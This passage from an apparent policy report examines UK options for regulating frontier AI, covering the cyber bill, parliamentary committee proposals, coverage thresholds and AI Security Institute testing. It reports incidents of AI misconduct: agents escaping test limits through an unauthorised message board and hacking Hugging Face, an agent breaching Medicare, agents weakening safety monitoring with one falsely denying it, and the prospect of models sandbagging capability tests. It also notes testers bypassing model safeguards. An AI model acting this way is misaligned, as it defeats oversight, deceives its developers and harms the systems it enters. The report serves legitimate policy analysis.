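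These are real gains, and they needed no new law. The total is harder to interpret, because it does not distinguish trivial flaws from dangerous ones and nobody knows how many the AI missed. The fall from 50 days to eight may matter more. An attacker with AI tools can exploit a published flaw quickly, so each day that a department leaves it open is now riskier.

Planning for incidents with AI agents has only begun. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that such an incident could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. AISI, the culture department and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the state's cyber defence agency, are working out how to respond. In *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Woollacott (2026) quoted Narayan as saying it was "likely, if not inevitable"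 that Britain would suffer a major attack like the one in Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal. A response plan can settle which official contacts the developer, but it cannot by itself oblige the developer to switch the agent off.

The government also promised to support verification, which means checking what a developer says about how it built and tested a model. Narayan wants to draw on Britain's experience in designing computer hardware. For instance, a chip could record how much computing a training run used, and inspectors could check that record without seeing the model. The technology is young, but it could help directly with the problem of unequal information. It would also matter for any international agreement, because few governments will restrain their own companies unless they can check that other governments are doing the same.

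Of the £500 million in the 2026 Budget, only the money for testing frontier AI adds to what the state knows about the models. The rest makes Britain harder to attack, which is worth doing whether or not Parliament passes an AI bill.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The legislative part of the package is an amendment to a bill that ministers designed for another purpose. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure to protect their computer systems, and also cover some digital services. A minister introducing the bill in a debate on Westminster Brief conceded that the regulations had "fallen out of date", but promised that "we regulate only where we must".

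The bill extends the regulations to data centres and to managed service providers, the firms that run other organisations' IT. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers, whose failure would disrupt an essential service. A minister explained in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)* that later parts of the bill let the secretary of state add sectors, issue a code of practice and, where national security requires it, give directions.

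Under the 2018 regulations, an operator has up to 72 hours to report a serious incident. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) sets out the new timetable:

- within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, the organisation sends a first notice with basic facts
- within 72 hours, it sends a fuller report on the nature and effects of the incident
- after that, digital service providers, managed service providers and data centres must tell the customers whom the incident has probably harmed

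The NCSC receives the reports alongside the regulator. Organisations must also report significant security breaches that have not yet interrupted any service, which the old rules did not clearly require. This partly extends reporting to near misses, but only for the organisations that the bill covers.

Near misses involving AI had already come up on 5 February, when the Conservative shadow minister Ben Spencer moved an amendment on incident reports (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). It would have made organisations state whether an incident involved a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system, including one whose effects somebody had "mitigated or prevented". In October, eight months later, Narayan was still considering how to identify and report near misses. The delay is awkward for a government that wants to learn before it legislates, because officials would learn from such reports.

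Other parliamentarians asked for more. Computer Weekly described a proposal, backed by 11 MPs but not by the government, to let the secretary of state turn off data centres or AI systems in an emergency. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that in September peers pressed for a similar "kill switch". *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) reported that ministers were by then adding powers of their own, starting with one to keep risky technology suppliers out of critical infrastructure.

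The AI clause followed on 19 October. Smith explained that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the model and its developer could count as a critical supplier, even if the developer is abroad. Officials could then inspect the developer and require it to test its own models, and ministers could impose sanctions if it refused. On this reading, the power depends on an essential service using the model. It would be hard to apply to a model that a company is still running only inside its own laboratory, so the gap that sector regulators leave would remain.

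Smith also complained that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left perhaps a single day to examine it. That criticism is fair, and it shows a drawback of narrow measures. A separate AI bill would receive a full debate on its principles and then go to a committee that hears evidence. An amendment to a nearly finished bill can create wide powers with far less scrutiny, though Telecompaper reported that ministers would consult industry on the secondary legislation.

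Whether reporting works will depend largely on which organisations are covered, what counts as frontier AI and what counts as an incident, as Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster. Baker also said that companies have been reporting breaches by AI agents months after they happened, often because nobody had noticed them. A deadline of 24 hours after a company becomes aware of a breach does not help it notice the breach sooner. Palo Alto Networks sells monitoring products and gains if the law requires monitoring, but the Australian case supports Baker's point, because OpenAI's agent was in the portal months before the breach came to light.

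The bill has taken more than a year, which is slow for a response to a fast-changing technology. Ministers introduced it on 12 November 2025. It finished its Commons committee stage in February 2026, was carried over into the new session and reached the Lords in June. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. Supporters of state expertise can cite this timetable as a reason not to depend on statutes, though their opponents can reply that work on the next one should therefore start now.

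### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Late on Thursday 26 November, two days after the Commons debate, the Department for Work and Pensions detected an attempt to break into its systems. The department pays pensions and benefits to millions of people and spends more than any other. It took several services offline as a precaution, and on Saturday it confirmed that the attack was deliberate. Pylas (2026) reported in *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* that payments went out as normal and that the department had no evidence that anyone's personal details had been compromised. By Sunday a senior minister was warning of more such attacks, according to McKeon (2026) in *Cyber attacks could become more frequent, minister warns after DWP incident*.

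On Monday 30 November Burnham told MPs that the DWP hack had been "an AI-enabled attack". ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) noted that the prime minister gave no details and that Downing Street was more cautious, saying only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools. Nobody had said publicly how the attackers got in, who they were, or whether an AI agent had run the attack or helped people to carry it out.

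There is no public sign that the attack changed the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and a rapid review of cyber defences in every department, and ministers needed no new powers for either. Adding to the bill would also have been difficult, because by late November the two Houses were settling their remaining differences, and Parliament's rules restrict new material at that stage.

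The bill would not have covered the department either. It places duties on essential services and their suppliers, while central government follows its own cyber security strategy. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)*, Narayan defended a related exemption for IT providers controlled by public authorities, arguing that this strategy is already mandatory for government organisations. An internal strategy can set the same standards as a law, but no outside regulator can penalise a department that fails to meet them.

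The attack is therefore less relevant to the case for a frontier AI law than its timing suggested. It came four days before Burnham's warning of a tipping point. The NCSC had said shortly before the attack that AI-assisted attacks were rising sharply but exploited old, known weaknesses. If this attack did the same, the best protection was to find and repair those weaknesses sooner, as the pilots were doing. A duty on developers might have made the tools harder to obtain, unless the attackers were using an open-weight model.

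### Experts without powers

Critics of the government's approach say that a company can ignore an expert who has no powers. Narayan's own message to developers on 12 October was "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but the developer decides whether its control is adequate. If AISI disagreed, it could tell the company, tell ministers or publish its findings, and the company could still release the model. By 2024, developers had withheld some models from the institute despite their promises at Bletchley Park.

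The usual reply is that legal powers are of little use without experts. An official who can demand access to a model still has to know which abilities to look for and how to bring them out. The company might supply a version that behaves differently from the one it sells, and only a skilled tester would notice. This is a persuasive case for building expertise, and hardly anyone who wants a law disputes it, but the government also has to show that the law should wait for that expertise. Parliament can pass an Act and postpone the date on which its powers begin until the regulator has enough staff. AISI has now been operating for three years, so the claim that the state knows too little to legislate is weaker than it was in 2023, though retaining experts is a separate difficulty.

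A better defence of the present arrangement is that companies may show a research partner things they would hide from a body able to fine them. If so, a law could give the state more authority but leave it with less information. Outsiders cannot tell how much information AISI would lose, because they cannot see what companies tell it now.

Parliament could reduce that risk by giving the powers to investigate and to punish to different bodies, as it does in aviation. Inspectors from the Air Accidents Investigation Branch can enter a crash site and require people to give evidence, but their job is to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. The Civil Aviation Authority enforces the rules. AISI could in principle have a right to see models and investigate incidents, while ministers gave any enforcement to another body. Muncaster quotes Narayan as wanting to make sure that "serious AI incidents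 can be properly reviewed", and such a right would be a modest way to do that.

### What would lead ministers to legislate

A policy of learning first and legislating later needs some account of when to legislate. In the September letter to Byrne, Narayan (2026) enclosed an article from the Times as a statement of the government's approach. Narayan also promised to examine how "existing institutions and regulatory framework need to respond as the technology develops", but did not say in the letter what development would call for a new law. In October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary", which leaves ministers to decide later what is necessary.

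Ministers could have been more specific without giving up their flexibility. They might have said that they would bring in a bill if a developer refused AISI access to a model, released one after AISI had found its safeguards inadequate, or concealed a serious incident. They might also have set a date, such as the end of Britain's G20 presidency, after which they would stop waiting for an international agreement. A published trigger would give companies a reason to cooperate, since they could avoid a law by behaving well. But it would also show them exactly how much they could get away with, and the list might omit an event that justified a law.

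Some events that could have prompted a general law have already happened. Developers withheld models, a foreign government suspended AISI's access, and AI agents broke into the systems of several governments. Ministers responded to the last two with diplomacy and an amendment to the cyber bill. They may have been right that each problem needed only a limited response, but anyone waiting for a general law would struggle to say what kind of incident would be enough to prompt one.

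Ministers have also given reasons for delay that new knowledge would not remove. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan said at the Labour conference that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and had in effect already banned it. Reynolds argued in December that no single country could legislate the risks away. If either is right, the case for a British law will be no stronger however much AISI learns about frontier models. The argument for building expertise first implies that a law becomes more attractive as officials learn how to write a good one, whereas Reynolds's argument makes it depend on what other countries agree to do.

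## The case for a frontier AI law and a regulator

Supporters of a British law agree that officials still have a lot to learn and that other countries' decisions matter. But they think Parliament could now give the government powers it lacks, some of which would help officials learn. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the fullest British case for this view in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026.

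According to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee began on 13 October by hearing former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain the safety concerns that led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded, followed by AISI and government officials. Four weeks later the committee agreed its report, which it describes as the first of a series. The committee's case is partly economic. It cites estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argues that this will not happen unless people trust the technology.

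### Ten gaps in the state's powers

The committee's ten gaps fall into four groups, according to what the state would be able to do if Parliament closed them.

| What the state could do | Gaps that the committee named |
|---|---|
| See what developers are doing | No statutory power to get access to models; no compulsory reporting of incidents; too little protection for whistleblowers |
| Check their claims | No definition of acceptable harm and risk; no independent verification of safety claims; no safety evidence before release |
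| Stop something dangerous | Weak controls on internal use, training and containment; no power to restrict or halt deployment; weak safeguards for irreversible release |
| Hold someone liable | Inadequate liability and redress |

Officials have to see what a developer is doing before they can use any other power, so the gap in protection for whistleblowers matters. British employment law protects workers who report a danger to health or safety, or a breach of a legal obligation. No law obliges a developer to test its models for dangerous abilities, so an employee who reports that the company skipped its tests cannot cite a breach and must argue that the model itself is a danger. A duty to test would therefore help whistleblowers even if Parliament left employment law alone. It would mainly help people who work in Britain, such as staff at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London.

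Checking a developer's claims requires a standard, which may be the hardest gap to fill. For industrial hazards, the Health and Safety Executive has treated a yearly chance of death of one in 10,000 as the most a member of the public should have to bear, and one in a million as broadly acceptable. Engineers can estimate such figures because pumps and valves fail often enough for them to measure the rate. Nobody can do the same for the chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. A frontier law would probably have to define unacceptable risk by what a model can do, such as give an untrained person substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. At present each company writes its own limits and decides whether it has kept to them. The committee wants government, accountable to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept.

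A regulator's power to stop a model should depend on how the company deploys it. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can withdraw it, so a regulator could allow the release and order the model off the market later. After an open-weight release, such an order would come too late. If a company uses a model only internally, there is no release to block, so the regulator would need rules about training or about what the model may do inside the company.

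A clear rule on liability would settle, for instance, whether a hospital or the developer pays when an AI system injures a patient.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would partly close a few of these gaps. In July, parliamentarians complained that the bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it", as Howse (2026) reported in *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*. Smith reads the October amendment as allowing officials to inspect and test developers whose models an essential service uses. That would give officials some access and verification, but it would not define acceptable risk, protect whistleblowers or determine who pays for harm.

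### Five approaches

The committee thinks that no single kind of law is enough, and that five may be necessary together:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

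A criminal offence may deter a fraudster, but it has little effect when an AI agent breaks into a system without being told to. A right to a remedy helps only after someone has been harmed. An international convention could cover laboratories abroad, but negotiators may take years to agree one.

The duty to prevent harm is the most ambitious. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 places a similar duty on employers, who must protect people so far as is reasonably practicable. An employer facing prosecution has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Such a duty would make AI developers responsible for dangers that Parliament had not thought of. Its weakness is vagueness. Employers know roughly what the 1974 Act requires because courts and inspectors have applied it to many workplaces. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a court might not hear a case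 about one for years, so developers would depend heavily on the regulator's guidance.

Burnham accepts much of this in principle. On 30 November the prime minister set out four principles for the international talks:

- people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong, and intervene
- developers must be open about risks and report incidents rapidly
- independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, must check how developers manage risk
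- AI should be a force for good, with developers keeping powerful models away from bad actors

Byrne replied that these principles echoed the committee's report. Agreeing on principles is easier than agreeing on the clauses of a bill, but the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether British law should require developers to follow them.

### Why the regulator would not be AISI

The committee wants the new powers to go to a regulator separate from AISI. It wrote that AISI's work has depended on voluntary cooperation and access to talented people, and that both need protecting. Companies might confide less in a body that could fine them, and some researchers would not want the job of imposing fines. There is also a democratic objection to having the same body test the models and set the pass mark, because unelected technical staff would then be deciding how much danger the public should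 accept.

The campaign group ControlAI has instead proposed turning AISI itself into an independent regulator with authority to enforce safety standards. That would be quicker, because AISI already has the specialists and a new regulator would have to compete with it for them. A third design, in Holmes's 2023 private bill, would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps between them and monitor systemic risks.

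Separating the regulator from AISI would only partly protect AISI's relations with companies. The regulator would need model tests, and if it relied on AISI's results, companies would come to see an AISI test as the first step towards enforcement. Parliament could limit the damage by requiring AISI to pass on only serious findings, so that companies could still discuss smaller problems with it freely.

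### The human rights committee's broader bill

Two months before *Guardrails for growth*, another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, also called for an AI bill, but for different reasons. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed an inquiry that began in July 2025 and received more than 70 written submissions. The report concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

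These harms can come from ordinary systems, so a law limited to frontier models would do little about them. The committee wants duties to apply along the whole supply chain, from the company that designs a system to the organisation that uses it. It mainly objects that large developers can pass liability to their customers, who have less money and are less able to spot the risks. If an employer buys software that wrongly flags a worker, the worker has a claim against the employer. But the employer cannot see how the software reached its result, and the contract may prevent it from recovering anything from the developer. The committee would require both the developer and the employer to carry out due diligence, in proportion to their role and the seriousness of the risk.

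The committee also proposed sorting AI by risk, much as the European Union does. Low-risk systems, such as those for planning social events, would face light requirements, while high-risk ones would need approval before anyone could supply or use them (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee called for a single statutory regulator that could issue codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. It warned that putting a person somewhere in an automated process does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement.

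The two committees' proposals overlap on statutory powers and the responsibility of developers, but they would create very different regulators. A frontier regulator might supervise fewer than a dozen companies with a small, highly technical staff. The human rights committee's regulator would supervise thousands of organisations, many of which have never trained a model. Requiring prior approval for so many systems would also cost much more and could delay useful ones. If ministers put both sets of proposals into one bill, arguments over recruitment software and police cameras could hold up the powers over frontier models. The case for two bills is strong, though prisoners and workers might then wait longer for the bill that protects them.

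The human rights committee goes further than the business committee by proposing to ban the development and supply of very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade human control. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support a ban proposed by Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. ControlAI has drafted an *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence and create powers to monitor compliance. According to Breese, no country has a law specific to superintelligence.

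If Narayan is right that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, the country would lose little from a ban, but the ban would have limited effect until other countries adopted one. A ban would also be hard to draft, because whether a model can evade control depends partly on the safeguards around it. The same model might therefore be lawful in one laboratory and unlawful in another.

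### Public opinion

Large majorities of the British public support AI regulation. Holmes cites 2025 research by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 89 per cent supported an independent regulator, but does not give the sample or the question's wording. An earlier survey by the institute and the Alan Turing Institute, *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), covered 3,513 people across the United Kingdom in late 2024. Seventy-two per cent said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, and 88 per cent thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public.

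In a YouGov poll of about 2,300 British adults in January 2025, 87 per cent said they would back a law requiring AI developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60 per cent would outlaw AI that is smarter than humans. ControlAI, which campaigns for such laws, commissioned the poll and chose the questions.

Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, which may have increased support. But neither question mentioned a drawback. Most people will agree that a company should prove its product is safe, but fewer might if the question added that the newest models could reach Britain months late. The polls show that a government would not have to overcome public hostility to pass a law. They are much weaker evidence of which law people would want, or whether the issue would affect their vote.

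### The incidents of 2026

Supporters of a law most often cite a breach in Australia. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

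In the Medicare case, a British duty to report incidents anywhere in the world would have obliged OpenAI to tell a British regulator, but only once OpenAI knew of the breach. The regulator could then have warned Australia, though the duty would not have kept the agent out. The duty would be more useful if an agent got into an NHS system. The NHS must already report serious incidents that it notices, but the developer may have records of what its agent did that the NHS lacks. Parliament would also need to oblige developers to review those records, because a reporting deadline that starts when a company notices a breach would otherwise favour companies that do not look for breaches.

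The next month, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described the incident in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what reporting requirements existed for such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The incident is relevant to the gap in containment because the harm occurred during a test, so a check made just before public release could have come too late. A British containment rule would probably not have changed the outcome either, unless OpenAI had followed it in its American laboratories in order to sell in Britain.

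Anthropic had similar failures. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. A simple rule that someone outside the team must first confirm that the test environment is sealed might well have prevented these break-ins. But a frontier AI law would require more of these tests of dangerous abilities, which could cause more such accidents unless the law also required containment.

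In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported. OpenAI found the problem without outside inspectors. Inspectors who regularly checked that the monitoring was working might have found it sooner, but they might equally have missed it.

The clearest case for a new power concerns access to evidence rather than an accident. In November the independent evaluator METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR had seen internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Byrne raised this with Burnham on 30 November. Anthropic may have a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but that reason does not justify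 keeping it from governments. A regulator with a right of access could read the full assessment in confidence, so a law would almost certainly have changed what officials knew in this case.

Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. A developer with no published cases may have safer agents, or it may be less candid. Without compulsory reporting, nobody outside the company can tell which. Ministers who respond to published incidents will also put most pressure on the companies that disclose them.

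### Which developers a law would cover

A frontier law has to say which developers it applies to. California and the European Union both use a threshold of training computation, and California's is higher, at 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less. A British law with California's threshold would therefore have missed most of the year's models from one of the leading developers.

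*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in one year and about 2.8 × 10^24 in two. To keep covering models of the same ability, Parliament or a regulator would have to divide the compute threshold by about six every year. Outsiders would also struggle to tell who had crossed it. Kaplan noted that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models had typically been too high.

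A threshold based on revenue avoids these problems. New York has set one at $500 million a year. Companies publish accounts, auditors check them, and start-ups know they are exempt. A revenue test also applies to the developer rather than to a particular model, so the law could cover what the company does before it releases anything. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A well-funded laboratory might build a very capable model before it has anything to sell, and a developer that gives away open-weight models may earn little from them. A large retailer could pass the revenue test without doing any frontier research, so the law would also have to say what kind of work counts.

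A threshold based on capability comes closest to what people worry about. The law could cover, for example, any model that can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended software without human help. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it, and a developer could train its model to do badly on the test to escape the law. General measures of capability have faults too. OpenAI's leaders have suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, but Kaplan objected that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

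The most workable law would probably use a company's revenue, or its spending on AI development, to determine whether it must register, report incidents and give access to its models. Capability tests could then determine which of those models need stronger safeguards. The regulator would also need the power to designate a developer that fell below the financial thresholds but had built something dangerous. British competition law offers a partial precedent, because the Competition and Markets Authority can designate large technology firms for special rules. However, its investigations can take nine months, and a frontier AI regulator would have to act much faster.

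### From safety evidence to penalties

Before releasing a model, a developer could submit a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the model's risks are within legal limits. The developer might show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or that safeguards prevent people from using that ability.

No amount of testing can prove that a model is safe. Suppose testers try 3,000 times to get a model to help with a weapon and fail every time. They can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about one in 1,000. If people made a million similar attempts after release, as many as about 1,000 could succeed. Real attackers may also find methods that the testers never tried. A law requiring developers to "prove" safety, though popular, would therefore ban every capable model if taken literally. Parliament would have to ask for something weaker, such as evidence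 that satisfies a competent regulator, and accept that the regulator will sometimes be wrong.

In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie proposes that the state start by enforcing the promises AI companies have already made to identify and manage risks, test models before deployment and be open with government about how they do it. Ritchie also argues that regulating models as well as their uses could reduce the total burden, because a fault in a model that hundreds of businesses use is cheaper to fix once, in the model itself. The companies would struggle to argue that their own promises were unworkable. But they made those promises when there was no penalty for breaking them, and a law that went no further would largely leave the companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

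Parliament would then have to decide whether a developer needs permission to release a model or only has to notify the regulator and wait. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a company that wants to buy a business in a sensitive sector must notify the government, which has 30 working days to review the purchase. The government can take another 30 working days for a full assessment and extend that by 45, so the longest standard review takes about five months. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, though meant for a different purpose, falls between the initial review and the longest one.

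A fixed deadline would protect developers from an indecisive regulator, provided they could release a model if the regulator had not responded by then. It would also put pressure on an understaffed regulator to approve models. Because developers update their models constantly, the law would have to exempt small changes. Otherwise, the approval requirement would delay repairs to the faults it is meant to catch.

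Penalties would have to be large enough to matter to the biggest companies. The Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, or £18 million if that is more. A sensible law would also be fairly lenient towards a company that reports its own failure and very severe towards one that conceals it. If a company thinks there is a one-in-five chance that anyone will discover an incident, reporting it is cheaper only if the fine for hiding it is more than five times the cost of reporting it.

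### Whether a statute would age too quickly

The trouble with the 10^26 threshold supports the objection that a law on AI goes out of date before it has much effect. That is a good reason for Parliament to write an Act without numbers or test methods. The human rights committee prefers broad principles in the statute, with the details in codes of practice that a regulator can revise more quickly. The duties themselves need not go out of date, since it will still be useful in twenty years for a company to report that its AI has broken into a hospital's computers.

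This flexibility would weaken parliamentary scrutiny. Parliament debates a bill line by line, but it rarely examines regulations or codes as closely, and it usually has to accept or reject regulations whole. People who fear regulatory capture would also have more reason to worry, because companies with large policy teams could shape the codes after public attention had moved on. Parliament could require the regulator to publish its reasons for every change, and could make the most intrusive powers expire unless both Houses renewed them. These safeguards would make the law less predictable for companies, but they seem justified when officials have wide powers over a technology that nobody fully understands.

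### Risks that arise before release

A pre-release check does nothing about harm that occurs before release, and a company might never release its most dangerous model. This objection has become more serious as companies use AI to build their next models. In the letter that Burnham read out on 30 November, AISI judged, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

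Ministers have so far said little in response. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive abilities. Narayan repeated the government's position that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, and added that AISI's job was to build the evidence on risks. Regulation at the point of use would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test.

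The business committee anticipated the problem, since one of the ten gaps it identified concerns internal deployment, training and containment. To close that gap, Parliament would have to attach duties to events other than a model's release. A developer might have to notify the regulator before it starts an unusually large training run, when it first uses a new model internally, or when it lets AI agents change the code that trains their successors. It might also have to show that staff can shut the agents down and that the agents cannot switch off the monitoring.

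British inspectors could enforce such rules at Google DeepMind's offices in London. For laboratories abroad, a British regulator could only make good internal controls a condition of selling in Britain and demand evidence of them. Enforcing the rules abroad will require an international agreement as well as a British law. Until that agreement exists, the regulator would have to judge the most advanced internal systems largely from what companies chose or agreed to show it.

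## What the AI Security Institute's testing has shown and what it cannot show

Since 2023 AISI has worked from what companies agree to show it, and each side in the British debate bases its argument on a judgement of how well that has gone. Ministers treat AISI as proof that the state can understand frontier AI without a law. MPs who want a law point to the powers AISI lacks. Supporters of restraint mention AISI less, but their approach depends on someone outside the companies being able to tell when a threat has become concrete.

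### AISI's place in government

AISI is a directorate of a government department, and no Act of Parliament established it. It started in the technology department and has been part of the Cabinet Office since July 2026. Ministers can change its remit or its leaders without a vote, and Peter Kyle changed its remit this way in 2025. Its leadership has also changed quickly. Adam Beaumont was director at the end of 2025, having joined only a few months earlier (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). Henry de Zoete held the post by September 2026 and now shares it with Nate Burnikell.

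AISI is well funded for a body of its kind. ABC News reported that AISI's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much, which would put AISI's budget at about $80 million. That is still very little compared with what the companies it examines spend.

AISI advertises "priority access to top models" on its website, along with a research agreement with Google DeepMind. In May 2026 it also announced a partnership with Microsoft to test dangerous abilities and safeguards. AISI can test an open-weight model without such an agreement once the developer has published it.

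### From access to report

An evaluation begins when a developer gives AISI access to a version of a model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives the fullest public account of what happens next. Testers connect to the model over the internet, as a customer's software would. Sometimes they get access before the public release, and sometimes the model has different safeguards from the public version.

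The testers then set tasks that suit the danger they are worried about. The simplest are questions or short exercises that software can mark, such as breaking into a computer to find a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is harder because the model must attack a simulated network over many steps. AISI also asks specialists to try to get past a model's safeguards, and runs trials comparing people who use AI with people who have only the internet.

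Much of the skill in testing is getting the best performance from a model. Testers build a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and helps it plan. AISI spent two weeks improving one scaffold, which raised a leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also needed about an eighth as much text to reach a 25 per cent success rate. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers had too little time to improve the scaffold.

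AISI usually runs each task ten times and averages the results. For scientific questions, it compares the model with people who have doctorates or similar experience. AISI reported that models beat biology experts by up to 60 per cent, which is easy to misread because the figure is relative. The experts averaged only 38 per cent on those questions, so the best model scored about 61 per cent.

After testing, AISI gives its results to the developer and others in government. It may publish some of them later, often without naming the model.

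### Inspect

AISI runs many of these tests on Inspect, software that it wrote and released free in 2024. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a method for attempting them and a rule for marking the answers. Inspect then runs the tasks on the tester's chosen model and records what the model did.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) reported in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national safety institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect. They think it could become the industry's standard tool if the government keeps funding it, which would also make it cheaper to start new testing firms.

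Inspect, AISI's testing software, has probably given Britain more influence over how others test AI than any rule has. When two institutes use it, they can compare results and find each other's mistakes. It is less useful to outsiders who want to check AISI's most sensitive findings, because AISI keeps the details of the tasks behind them secret to prevent misuse. Inspect also doesn't give anyone access to unreleased models.

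### Two years of tests

The Trends Report combined two years of test results from more than 30 AI systems. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes it as AISI's first public overview of the most advanced AI. The report's main message was that AI is advancing quickly.

| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for someone with one to three years' experience | Under 9% solved (late 2023) | 50% solved |
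| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% solved (late 2023) | Over 40% solved |
| Simplified versions of steps an AI would need to copy itself across the internet | Under 5% solved (early 2023) | Over 60% solved |

AISI measured the length of cyber tasks by how long they would take a human expert. It estimated that the length of task a model could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months, which would make it eight times longer after two years. By 2026 AISI had found that the doubling time had shortened to a few months and that the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend.

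Results on the cyber ranges changed just as fast. In the 2025 results, models increasingly managed the first of nine objectives in one range, but rarely the second or third. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations. The two results may come from different ranges, so comparing them doesn't give an exact measure of progress. Even so, a minister relying on the December report would have been badly out of date by May.

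AISI tested people as well as models on biology. People with no scientific background who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure, compared with a group who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, about one in three of the AI group would have. Writing a procedure is easier than carrying it out. AISI also reported that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, but it has published much less about those.

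AISI's specialists got past the safeguards of every system they tested. This took 10 minutes for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against most heavily, and AISI found much less progress in other areas. More capable models were not reliably better protected. Protection depended mostly on how much effort the company put in. That is an argument for making the effort compulsory, although the improvement from minutes to hours came without any British law requiring it.

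### How far open-weight models are behind

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match the abilities of closed models. The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched a model five months older.

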